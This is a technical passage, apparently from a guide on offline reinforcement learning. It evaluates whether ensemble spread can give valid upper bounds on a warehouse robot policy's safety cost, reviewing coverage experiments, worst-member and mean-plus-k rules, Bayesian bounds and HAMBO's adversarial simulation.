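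None of these differences can reveal a spill that isn't in the log. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the most effective remedy used information from outside the ensemble. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse. The warehouse owner can't measure the new policy's cost before deployment, but staff could drive the robot through the narrow aisle by remote control. Even a few dozen trips would give the members collision data for the aisle, where their predictions now depend only on their starting weights and design.

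## How well spread follows true error away from the data

Ensemble members can agree on a wrong prediction, and only experiments can show how often real networks do this. The experiments must measure the true error outside the training data, which researchers can do with a simulator but the warehouse owner can't.

### Two tests on simulated robots

In the most direct test, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of seven models to predict the next state of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, using data from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. For each step, they compared the ensemble's uncertainty with the squared error of its next-state prediction.

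In the first test, the models trained on data from one policy and were tested on data from other policies for the same robot. For example, models trained only on data from an expert had to predict the motion of a robot that acted at random.

The second test is closer to the owner's problem, because a policy search determines which states the models have to predict. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty for uncertainty, so the policies could exploit the model's errors. They kept the five policies whose predicted reward most exceeded their real reward and recorded their runs in the model. For every step of these runs, they loaded the model's state and action into the physics simulator, calculated the true next state, and compared it with the model's prediction. Each comparison started from the model's own state, so it measured the error of that step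 alone.

The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which compares only how the two order the steps. It is 1 if the ensemble is always more uncertain about steps with larger errors, and 0 if there is no relation.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, replayed runs | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, replayed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
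| Ensemble standard deviation, noise included | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise level | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best, but it includes the noise the members predict. The largest pairwise difference measures disagreement alone and did almost as well. The last two measures were nearly useless for HalfCheetah, so the choice of measure can matter a lot.

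If uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution after a suitable rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that, of two steps picked at random, the one with the larger uncertainty also has the larger error about 81% of the time. A correlation of 0.61 lowers this to about 72%, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. For HalfCheetah, the ranking therefore became clearly worse on the runs where policies exploited the model, which are the runs that matter most. Lu and colleagues call these results relatively poor. For Hopper, the ranking was as good as before, and two robots are too few to say which result is typical.

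The ordinary linear correlation between ensemble standard deviation and squared error was 0.52 for HalfCheetah and 0.55 for Hopper in the replayed runs, so a straight-line fit explains only 27% and 30% of the variation in squared error. Adding models to the ensemble sometimes improved the correlation and sometimes reduced it, depending on the robot, the dataset and the measure.

Neither correlation depends on the scale of the uncertainties, so the results can't show whether a margin of two spreads or twenty would have been large enough.

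### Catching the largest errors

The models' errors tended to come in spikes. The typical error grew with the length of a simulated run, but within a single run a model could make one very wrong prediction and then return to accurate ones. This suggests using the spread to detect the spikes.

To test this use, Lu and colleagues counted the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as events and checked how well each uncertainty measure detected them. They did the same for the steps farthest from the data, measured by distance to the nearest logged state and action. The table gives the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots and all datasets.

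| Share of steps counted as events | Large errors: area under the curve | Large errors: average precision | Far from the data: area under the curve | Far from the data: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary step. An area of 0.93 is well above the 0.5 that guessing gives, but ordinary steps are far more common than events. Among 10,000 steps, the worst 1% are 100 events and the other 9,900 are ordinary. With an area of 0.93, about 690 of those ordinary steps rank above an event on average.

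Average precision takes this imbalance into account. The steps are sorted from highest to lowest uncertainty, and average precision is the mean, over all events, of the share of steps up to and including each event that were events. For the worst 1% of errors, guessing would give about 0.01, so 0.25 is a large improvement. It still means that, on average, about three quarters of the alarms raised by the time an event is found are false. This may be acceptable if an alarm only slows the robot down, but not if every alarm stops work for the shift.

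Uncertainty was better at detecting large errors than unfamiliar steps. One Hopper run contained steps close to the training data where the model was badly wrong, and steps far from the data where it was accurate. This helps the owner if the robot moves in the narrow aisle much as it does elsewhere, because the models may predict its motion well there, while a penalty based on distance from the data would rule out the aisle unnecessarily. However, a small spread doesn't show that the log covers a situation.

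### An accurate ranking of the wrong error

Lu and colleagues measured errors in the robot's predicted state, but the owner needs to know the errors in predicted cost. One situation can have a larger state error than another but a smaller cost error.

Suppose the ensemble members' predictions of the robot's position differ by 20 cm on an open floor, and their mean is also 20 cm off. No obstacle is nearby, so the predicted cost of zero is correct. Next to a shelf, the members differ by only 1 cm, and all predict that the robot will clear the shelf by about 3 cm. The robot is actually 5 cm closer to the shelf than predicted, so it collides. The spread is larger where the position error is larger, but the only error in cost occurs next to the shelf, where the spread is smaller.

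If each ensemble member also predicts the cost of the step, the user can measure their disagreement about cost directly. The robot experiments don't show how well that disagreement follows the error in cost, and they used simulators without real noise. In a warehouse where people and carts cross the robot's path, a measure that includes noise would also be high at busy spots that the model has learned well.

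### Multipliers that don't transfer

Even if spread ranks errors well, the owner still has to choose a multiplier. Ma and colleagues' adaptive multipliers varied widely between similar gridworlds, and the weights Lu and colleagues tuned for simulated robots also varied widely.

An automated search tuned the penalty for twelve datasets by choosing the uncertainty measure, its weight $\lambda$, the number of models and the length of the simulated runs. It selected the ensemble standard deviation for six of the datasets, including three for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot.

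| Dataset | Weight $\lambda$ | Models | Steps per simulated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.99 | 12 | 37 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 2.48 | 13 | 47 |
| Hopper, random | 4.46 | 6 | 47 |
| Walker2d, medium | 5.28 | 8 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.64 | 10 | 12 |
| Hopper, medium | 37.28 | 7 | 42 |

The largest weight is almost 38 times the smallest. Weights for the same robot also vary, by a factor of five for Walker2d and eight for Hopper. If the spread of a cost prediction were 0.5, the smallest weight would give a margin of 0.5 and the largest 18.6, nearly the owner's whole budget of 20.

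The search chose these weights to optimize reward, so they don't estimate the $k$ that a valid bound would need. It also changed several settings at once, so a high weight on one dataset may partly compensate for longer simulated runs or a different number of models. Each candidate had only one training run, so if reward hardly depends on the weight, chance could have decided between very different values. Still, there is no reason to expect a multiplier from one of these datasets to fit another.

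Lu and colleagues also tried a version that automatically adjusts the weight to bring the penalty towards a target size, using the same target for all datasets. Its average reward score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings chosen separately for each robot and dataset. So a rule for scaling the penalty can transfer even when the weight itself doesn't. But the rule doesn't take true error into account, so if the models became twice as wrong without disagreeing more, the penalty would stay the same.

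### Earlier tests with critics and reward models

The robot tests used models that predict one step at a time. An older, more indirect test used critics, which predict the whole future. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained ensembles of four and ten critics on one million transitions from an expert Hopper policy. They then trained a policy only to choose actions on which the critics disagreed least.

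The data contained only the expert's actions, so the policy would have imitated the expert if disagreement measured uncertainty perfectly. With both ensembles, the policy instead departed from the expert's actions and performed worse than the paper's proposed method, which learns to generate actions like those in the data. The policy had evidently found unfamiliar actions on which the critics agreed.

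The ensembles' value estimates stayed stable, while those of a standard learner trained on the same kind of data grew out of control. The ensemble of ten also estimated uncertainty better than the ensemble of four. Fujimoto and colleagues judged disagreement by how the policy behaved and didn't compare it with the critics' errors, so their test doesn't show how large those errors were. The critics also predicted reward rather than cost.

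Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, compared disagreement with error for models that predict which of two summaries people prefer. People's choices are partly random, so the true preference probabilities are unknown. Gleave and Irving so trained one model on the full set of human judgements and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the probabilities themselves.

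The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Of two comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 58% of the time with three members and about 62% with 42, by the same conversion as for the robots. That is not much better than guessing. Using disagreement to choose which summaries to label worked no better than choosing at random.

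The ensemble's combined predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched how often people agreed with it. An ensemble's average can be reliable even when the differences between its members contain little information. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, but a larger pretrained model wouldn't remove this cause if all members still started from it.

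### How often the bands contain the truth

Researchers can check whether a margin is large enough by turning the spread into a band around the prediction and counting how often the band contains the true value. The studies below count this over test cases for an already trained ensemble. The owner needs coverage over repeated logs, with a policy chosen from each log, but these counts still test the size of the spread.

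Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, trained 40 networks on each of nine standard datasets with a numerical target. They discarded the lowest and highest 2.5% of the predictions and used the remaining range as a 95% band. On average, these bands contained 63% of the true values, ranging from 39% to 92% depending on the dataset. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so there was no distribution shift.

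Part of the explanation is that the bands account for disagreement among the ensemble's members but not for noise in the outcomes. Suppose an ensemble's mean is exactly right for every case, its spread is 1, and individual outcomes scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 3. A band extending two spreads either side of the mean then contains only about half of the outcomes. On a wine-quality dataset, the ensemble's bands were about a quarter as wide as those of a simple linear regression, which allow for noise. The ensemble's bands contained 39% of the true values, and the regression's contained 94%.

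The owner wants to bound a policy cost, which is an average over many possible shifts. The error in $J_c$ therefore doesn't include the noise in a single shift, and the band should leave that noise out too, so Kompa and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often such a band would miss the policy cost.

If errors are normally distributed and keep a fixed ratio to the spread, the bands that contained 92% of the values would have needed a multiplier of about 2.2 to reach 95%, and those that contained 39% would have needed about 7.5. The calculation is rough and includes the effect of noise, but the multiplier doesn't transfer between datasets even when the target is coverage instead of reward.

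Kompa and colleagues tested ensembles on image classification under distribution shift. For each image, the ensemble produces a set of labels that together have at least 95% of the predicted probability, so the set already accounts for uncertainty about the outcome. On ordinary images of handwritten digits, the sets contained the correct digit 99.8% of the time. On rotated images, this fell to 51.6% on average over rotations from 15 to 180 degrees. The average set grew from 1.04 labels to 2.09, so the ensemble became less certain, but far too little for the sets to contain the correct digit 95% of the time.

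Ensembles did much better under another shift. Moving images of animals and vehicles sideways lowered the share only from 99.2% to 98.1%.

### Coverage falls as the shift grows

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested predictions of a single number from an image. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. One used only the spread of its members' predictions, and the other also included the noise that each member predicts. Before testing, they widened or narrowed all bands by the same amount so that exactly 90% of the values in held-out familiar data fell inside. This correction allows for ordinary noise even if the members don't predict any.

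In one task, Gustafsson and colleagues had models count the cells in synthetic microscope images. When the training and test images had the same range of counts, all methods covered close to 90% of the test cases. When the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200, coverage for the ensemble with predicted noise fell to about 59%. They also created three versions with smaller shifts, and coverage fell with each increase in the shift.

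The 59% is an average over a test set that includes many familiar images. If the test counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half of them lie within the training range. If the bands cover 90% of those, they cover only about 27% of the rest. A policy that spends most of its time in the narrow aisle is comparable to a test set of mostly unfamiliar images, so an average over a mixed test set could greatly overstate coverage for that policy.

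Similar problems occurred with real images. On six datasets, including satellite images from new countries and tissue samples from another hospital, no method reached 90% coverage. On two of them, the methods covered between 82% and 89%. On the tissue samples, most covered only 55% to 70%. All the bands had the correct width on average for familiar data, so the low coverage means they didn't widen enough when the data changed.

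Gustafsson and colleagues also tested some methods that could skip unfamiliar images. Methods that skipped images whose learned features were unlike those in the training data did comparatively well, but were still overconfident on many datasets.

### Too narrow even without noise

In a recent engineering study, the true values come from a deterministic simulation, so noise can't explain the failure. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The training data were 85 crash simulations that differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. Chavare then compared the prediction with five further simulations at one point on the front of the beam, over 101 moments of the crash.

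The band was the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of the true values if errors are normal and the spread is the right size. It contained 42.2% on average. By the same rough conversion as before, reaching 95% would have required a multiplier of about 7 instead of 2.

An upper bound on cost fails only when the true cost is above the band. The upper edge would have been too low in about 29% of cases if the misses were split evenly between the two sides, and in almost 58% if they were all above the band. The expected rate is 2.3%.

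Chavare also tested a single network that randomly switches off some of its units during each prediction. The spread over 50 such predictions gave bands that contained every true value in all five test runs. The average band width was between 12.6 and 15.3 mm, for a point that moves about 180 mm. This method needed one training run instead of ten, but the 100% coverage suggests the bands may have been wider than necessary.

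There are only five test runs, and neighbouring moments of the same crash aren't independent. It is also unclear how far the test runs are from the training data. They came from the same set of 90 designs as the training runs, but three of them have a listed thickness above the range the paper gives for that part. The result is therefore better evidence about the size of the spread than about what happens far from the data.

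The bands in these experiments contain different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Does the band include predicted noise? | Stated level | Share of true values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine numerical datasets, no shift, 40 networks | No, although the outcomes are noisy | 95% | 39% to 92% |
| Rotated digits | Yes, through the label probabilities | 95% | 52% on average |
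| Cell counts, wider range in the test | Yes, plus a fixed correction | 90% | About 59% |
| Bumper crashes, ten networks | No, and the simulator has none | About 95% | 42% on average |

### The case for ensembles

An ensemble can be overconfident and still be the best method available. Gustafsson and colleagues compared five common methods on real images, and the two ensembles performed best on coverage, band width and accuracy taken together. Kompa and colleagues tested methods on distorted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ensembles gave the best coverage relative to the size of their label sets at every level of distortion.

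Some results in reinforcement learning are also positive. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports good calibration for CBOP, an offline method that uses ensembles to make cautious value estimates. Gleave and Irving note that other researchers had earlier used ensemble disagreement to choose what to label, and that this helped in about three quarters of the robot and video-game tasks they tried. These ensembles didn't start from a shared language model.

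Agreement can also be informative about a whole dataset. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ways to predict how well a model will perform on unlabeled, shifted data. It finds that agreement between models can rank performance even where calibration fails. The warehouse owner could similarly use agreement to judge which of several buildings the models are likely to handle worst, but not how large their errors will be there.

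### Using spread to rank and flag

Spread is therefore most useful to the owner for decisions that depend on ranking, such as where to collect more data first. After deployment, the robot can also slow down or hand over to the old controller when spread suddenly rises. A wrong ranking or a false alarm wastes some time, but a margin that is too small can lead the owner to deploy an unsafe policy.

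A large spread is a good reason to be careful, but a small one doesn't justify skipping other checks. Fujimoto and colleagues' policy found actions with low disagreement outside the expert's behaviour, and the digit ensembles remained too confident about images they often got wrong.

Before relying on the ranking, the owner can also test it on the log, which contains episodes from the old controller and episodes in which staff drove the robot. The owner could train the ensemble on the controller's episodes and check whether its spread is largest where its cost errors are largest in the staff's episodes. This is the first of Lu and colleagues' two tests, applied to cost. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good result would be weaker evidence because the owner can't replay the new policy's simulated runs in the real warehouse. In HalfCheetah, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to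 0.61 on that kind of run.

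## Why neither rule guarantees coverage

Even if the ensemble's spread ranks errors correctly, it does not determine how often the bound fails. Coverage depends on how often the bound would hold over many logs, but the owner has only one. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links the members' disagreement to the errors across those logs. Several assumptions would provide that link, but an ordinary ensemble of cost models meets none of them.

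### What a guarantee repeats

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, explain that a confidence level refers to repeatedly sampling the data, training the network and constructing the interval. In the warehouse, each repetition would start with a new log from the same controller and staff.

Retraining with new seeds repeats only the second and third steps. If the owner trained a thousand ensembles on the log of a month that by chance had unusually few collisions, all thousand would underestimate the collision rate.

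*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) separates the variance due to the data from the variance due to training. Both this paper and *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) show that averaging $M$ members divides only the training variance by $M$. Averaging does not reduce the data variance, just as it does not reduce shared errors. The members' spread measures only the training variance.

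Sluijterman and colleagues used simulated datasets, for which they knew the true function, to estimate how much variance comes from training and how much from the data. In a simulation based on measurements of concrete, training contributed a variance of 6.45 and the data 6.02. The mean of five members then has a variance of $6.02+6.45/5\approx7.3$, and more than four fifths of it comes from the data. The members' standard deviation of 2.5 is close to the mean's 2.7 only because the two sources were about equally large here. In a second simulation, the data contributed more than training when the training set had fewer than 5,000 rows.

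Resampling whole datasets and retraining on each one imitates the missing first step, but its coverage also depends on conditions. Huang and colleagues prove correct coverage with as few as four trained networks if the networks are very wide, the rows are independent and the dataset is large. They tested this on 100 fresh datasets at a time, but always at the centre of the training range, unlike the narrow aisle. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) derives intervals for weighted ensembles, which also require large samples and a model that can represent the truth.

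A simple bootstrap, which trains each member on one resampled dataset, can do worse than an ordinary ensemble. In the concrete simulation, Sluijterman and colleagues measured the coverage of 80% intervals at each test point. Coverage typically differed from 80% by 57 percentage points for the simple bootstrap and 29 for the ordinary ensemble. With their own method, which repeats the last part of each member's training on newly simulated outcomes, the difference was 16 points.

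### Assumptions that would justify each rule

The worst-member rule has a simple justification if the real cost $J$ and the $M$ predictions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If ties also have probability zero, each of the $M+1$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The bound fails only when that number is the real cost, so

$$\Pr\big[J\le \max_i q_i\big]=\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

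This gives 83% for five members, and reaching 95% takes 19. The calculation doesn't require a normal distribution or any knowledge of the spread.

For the mean-plus-k rule, suppose that the real cost and the members' predictions are all independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference $J-\bar q$ then has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, because both the real cost and the mean vary. Dividing this difference by $s\sqrt{1+1/M}$, with $s$ calculated using divisor $M-1$, gives a $t$ distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. The multiplier for 95% coverage is therefore

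$$k=t_{0.95,\,M-1}\sqrt{1+\tfrac1M}.$$

For five members this is $2.13\times1.095\approx2.34$. The usual $k=2$ would give 93%, so under these assumptions it would be a reasonable choice.

Cantelli's inequality removes the need for a normal distribution. If the error $J-\bar q$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ over repeated logs, then

$$\Pr\big[J-\bar q\ge m+k\tau\big]\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

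Setting the right-hand side of Cantelli's inequality to 0.05 gives $k=\sqrt{19}\approx4.36$. A margin of 4.36 spreads still doesn't guarantee coverage for every distribution, because the inequality uses the true mean and variance of the error, and the ensemble supplies neither. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 between members' errors, the spread was 3.2 and the standard deviation of the error was 9.6. A margin of 4.36 spreads would be about 14, but the inequality requires about 42.

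### Why members trained on one log don't qualify

Exchangeable numbers must all have the same distribution. If the owner fixes the policy in advance, its real cost is the same number for every log, so a member's prediction could have the same distribution only if it were always exactly right. Exchangeability and the assumption of independent normal draws therefore both fail for any ensemble that makes errors.

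Independence between the members' errors would also help. If each of five members had its own separately collected log and was equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would be too low in only one of 32 cases, and the worst-member rule would cover about 97% of cases. Members that share a log lose this independence.

The table shows the effect on five members whose errors are normally distributed and average zero over repeated logs. The mean-plus-k rule uses $k=2$ and divisor $M-1$.

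| Correlation between members' errors | Coverage of the worst-member rule | Coverage of the mean-plus-k rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 55% | 57% |

The row for 0.5 has the same 83% and 93% as the previous calculations. If the real cost and the predictions are independent draws from one distribution, any two prediction errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5, because the same real cost is subtracted from each prediction. So the assumptions that would justify the rules also determine how much error the members share, and the owner can't check that from one log.

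At high correlations, coverage under both rules approaches 50%, the same as for a single unbiased prediction with no margin. Even this figure assumes that the errors average zero over many logs. If the old controller never uses the narrow aisle, every new log has the same gap, and the members may underestimate the cost every time.

### When more members make failure more certain

Suppose that, on the owner's log, retraining gives predictions normally distributed around 15 with a known standard deviation of 4. The policy's real cost is 25, so the members' predictions are centred 2.5 standard deviations too low.

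The mean-plus-k rule with $k=2$ adds 8 to the members' mean, so it covers the real cost only if that mean is at least 17. The mean of five members has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt5\approx1.8$ and reaches 17 in 13% of retrainings. With fifty members, the standard deviation drops to 0.57 and the mean reaches 17 in only 0.02% of retrainings. Adding members concentrates the bound around 23, which is too low.

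The worst-member rule needs at least one prediction of 25 or more. A single member has a 0.62% chance of this, so

$$\Pr\big[\max_i q_i\ge 25\big]=1-0.9938^{M}.$$

| Members | Retrainings covered by the mean plus two standard deviations | Retrainings covered by the worst member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 27% |

The worst-member rule improves as members are added, but it would take 481 members to reach 95% coverage. Even then, its bound would reach the real cost only through training noise, since the extra members add no information about the aisle.

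If the real cost were 21 instead of 25, adding members would help the mean-plus-k rule. Its bound would hold in 87% of retrainings with five members and in more than 99.9% with fifty. In a large ensemble, whether the bound holds depends almost entirely on whether the shared error is smaller than $k$ spreads.

These percentages are shares of retrainings on one log. Across repeated draws of the log, the coverage of a very large ensemble is the share of logs for which the error common to all members stays within the margin. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, going from five members to infinitely many raises coverage with $k=2$ only from 73% to 75%.

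### Fifty candidate policies

The calculations so far concern a single policy, but owners usually compare several. Suppose fifty candidates would all exceed the budget, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the check anyway. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{50}\approx92\%$, so an owner who deploys any policy that passes will probably deploy one that exceeds the budget.

If some candidates are really within budget, the owner might pick one of those rather than a false pass. But choosing the passing policy with the most deliveries may still favour a false pass, because cutting corners can increase both deliveries and collisions.

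The candidates also share one ensemble, so their false passes won't be independent. The chance of at least one false pass would stay at 5% if they always happened together, but could be close to 100% if they rarely overlapped.

A standard correction that works for any overlap is to divide the allowed failure rate by the number of candidates. Each of the fifty then gets 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%. But this makes the bounds much more demanding. Assuming independent normal draws, the multiplier for five members rises from 2.34 to 7.9. Assuming exchangeability, the worst-member rule would need 999 members.

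Policy training doesn't have a fixed number of candidates to divide by. Because it also searches out false passes, a 5% failure rate for policies chosen in advance is a poor guide to the policy it returns. The owner needs a bound that holds for all policies at once, which an admissible penalty would provide.

### Credible bounds

A Bayesian might object that imaginary logs are irrelevant because the owner has one log and one warehouse. A 95% credible bound is a number that the real cost is below with 95% probability, given the prior and this log.

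This view also restores the argument for the worst-member rule, provided the members are independent draws from the exact posterior. Given the log, the Bayesian treats the real cost as another draw from the same posterior, so it is exchangeable with the predictions. The highest of five predictions is then an 83% credible upper bound on the real cost.

Selection is less of a problem too. The posterior already accounts for the whole log, so its probabilities don't change when the owner uses the log to choose a policy. This protects a bound calculated from the full posterior, but doesn't fully protect one calculated from five draws, because a search can still find policies for which all five happen to be low.

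However, the 95% is an average over the warehouses that the prior describes, and coverage in one particular warehouse can be very different. Suppose the prior for the policy cost is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and the log gives an unbiased estimate $y$ that also has a standard deviation of 4. The posterior mean is halfway between 10 and $y$, and the posterior standard deviation is 2.83. The 95% credible bound is therefore

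$$U=\frac{10+y}{2}+1.645\times2.83 .$$

For a fixed real cost, only $y$ varies from log to log, so the coverage follows directly.

| Real policy cost | Share of logs for which the bound holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 14 | 91% |
| 18 | 63% |
| 22 | 25% |

If real costs follow the prior, these shares average exactly 95%. But the bound fails most often when the real cost is high, which is when the owner most needs it. More informative data reduce the problem; if the estimate had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, coverage at a real cost of 22 would rise to 83%. A log without the narrow aisle provides no such data, so the prior keeps most of its influence.

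Sluijterman and colleagues think credible intervals should ideally also have frequentist coverage, and note that researchers commonly test for it. Some intervals do well on these tests. Kompa and colleagues found that the 95% credible intervals of a Gaussian process covered between 89% and 99.9% of outcomes on nine datasets. On the same datasets, ensemble bands, which left out noise, covered 63% on average.

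The exact posterior of a neural network also can't be computed in practice. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, rigorous guarantees for approximate posteriors were still an open problem.

### HAMBO's adversarial simulation

*Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) provides the best case for a guarantee based on model uncertainty. Their method, HAMBO, gives a lower bound on a policy's reward from logged data. They point out that users can apply the same approach to safety constraints. For a cost, the lower bound becomes an upper bound.

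HAMBO starts from a model that predicts each coordinate $j$ of the next state as $\mu_j(s,a)$, with an uncertainty $\sigma_j(s,a)$. If $f$ is the true transition function without noise, the central assumption is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_j(s,a)-f_j(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } j .$$

This puts the true next state, before noise, inside a box around the prediction. During the simulation, an adversary $\eta$ chooses a point in the box at every step:

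$$s_{t+1}=\mu(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\eta(s_t,a_t)\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \eta_j\in[-1,1],$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the environment's own noise. In the cost version, the upper bound is the policy cost under the adversary that makes it as high as possible.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 40 cm from a shelf, with an uncertainty of 5 cm and $\beta=2$. The adversary can place the robot anywhere from 30 to 50 cm away. If it chooses 30 cm, the next prediction starts from there, and the adversary can push the robot closer again. After a few steps the robot may collide with the shelf, although the mean predictions show no collision.

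If the assumption holds, the true next state is always in the box, so one possible adversary reproduces the true transitions exactly. The policy's cost under that adversary is its real cost, so the highest cost over all adversaries is at least the real cost.

Like an admissible penalty, this gives a bound that holds for every policy at once, and it doesn't require the log to contain the states the new policy visits. If the model is very uncertain in the narrow aisle, the box is large there and the bound becomes loose but stays valid.

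Rothfuss and colleagues also prove a limit on how loose the bound can be, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of steps. They prove that the bound converges to the true value with more data, but the proof assumes that the log covers the region the new policy visits. The owner's bound for the narrow aisle could therefore be valid but still far above 20.

The proof also requires the worst adversary, but the continuous version of HAMBO trains its adversary with reinforcement learning. If training stops at a weaker adversary, the calculated cost is below the maximum, and the proof no longer covers it.

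### Where the multiplier comes from

For Gaussian processes, the multiplier has a formula. In the supplementary material to the paper, Rothfuss and colleagues give it as

$$\beta=B+\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n+1+\ln(d_s/\delta)\big)} .$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the true transition function. The norm measures how large and irregular the function is. The symbol $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $d_s$ is the number of state coordinates. The information capacity $\gamma_n$ measures the most that $n$ observations could reveal about the function.

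With four coordinates, $\delta=0.05$, $\sigma_\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma_n=20$, a limit of $B=1$ gives a multiplier of 1.7, and $B=5$ gives 5.7. The right limit can't be determined from the log, because $B$ applies to the whole function, including places without data. If the narrow aisle has a sudden dip in the floor, a value of $B$ that suits the wide aisle may be too small.

Gaussian processes also become impractical for large logs and states with many coordinates, so Rothfuss and colleagues use five neural networks that together approximate a Bayesian posterior. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, with divisor $M$. Since the approximation or the prior may be wrong, the method sets aside part of the log and rescales the uncertainty to match the errors there. The researchers state that this rescaling doesn't guarantee the central assumption. The held-out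 rows also come from the same log, so they don't show how wrong the networks are in the narrow aisle.

The neural version's printed formula also shifts the prediction by a multiple of the variance, whereas the theorem uses the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so the same multiplier would make the box ten times narrower. This may be a misprint, but it appears in both the paper and the supplement.

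Two simpler versions let the adversary choose among the five networks. In one, it can switch networks at every step. In the other, it must keep one network for the whole simulated run, which for cost amounts to applying the worst-member rule to the final policy cost. The proof would cover these versions if the adversary could reproduce the true transitions by choosing among the networks, but Xue and colleagues say this is rarely true in practice. For ensembles of more than about 20 networks, Rothfuss and colleagues advise replacing the worst estimate with a quantile.

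### How HAMBO performed

In a small demonstration, an agent has to cross a plane without entering a circle of radius 1. The logged data come from a policy that stays well clear of the circle, but the policy being tested cuts slightly into it. Simulation with the mean predictions wrongly showed the tested policy as safe, while HAMBO with the adversary correctly showed it as unsafe.

The larger tests used three simulated control tasks, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Rothfuss and colleagues saved versions of an agent during training, collected logs with mediocre versions and usually evaluated one of the best. All three neural versions of HAMBO gave valid lower bounds on reward for all five random seeds. Ordinary simulations with the same kind of model often overestimated the reward, especially in Hopper. Using one network per run always gave tighter bounds than switching networks at every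 step. In Pendulum with 400 steps, however, both gave bounds too pessimistic to fit in the plotted range.

These results support using pessimism, and the worst-member rule in particular. But five successes in five independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true coverage as low as 55%. Showing coverage of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. The tests include several dataset sizes and run lengths, but they reuse the same three tasks, so they don't amount to 59 independent trials.

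The evaluated policies were also trained in the real simulator, so no search had selected them for exploiting errors in the learned model. The supplement does include such a search, with policies trained against the adversary on two HalfCheetah datasets. These policies earned rewards comparable to those of other offline methods, but Rothfuss and colleagues don't report whether the bounds still held for them.

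## Calibrating spread against held-out errors

The owner can choose $k$ based on the ensemble's errors on episodes its members were not trained on, instead of setting $k=2$ by convention. Split conformal prediction uses such errors to construct a bound with guaranteed coverage, regardless of the error distribution or how poor the ensemble is. However, the guarantee applies to the cost of a single episode under the old controller, while the owner wants to know the policy cost of a new policy.

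### Choosing k from 99 reserved episodes

Suppose the owner reserves 99 of the old controller's episodes at random and trains the ensemble on the rest. For each reserved episode, the members predict the total cost from the information available at the start of the shift. This gives a mean prediction $\bar q_i$ and a spread $s_i$. The log contains the real cost $Y_i$, so the owner can calculate a score:

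$$V_i=\frac{Y_i-\bar q_i}{s_i}.$$

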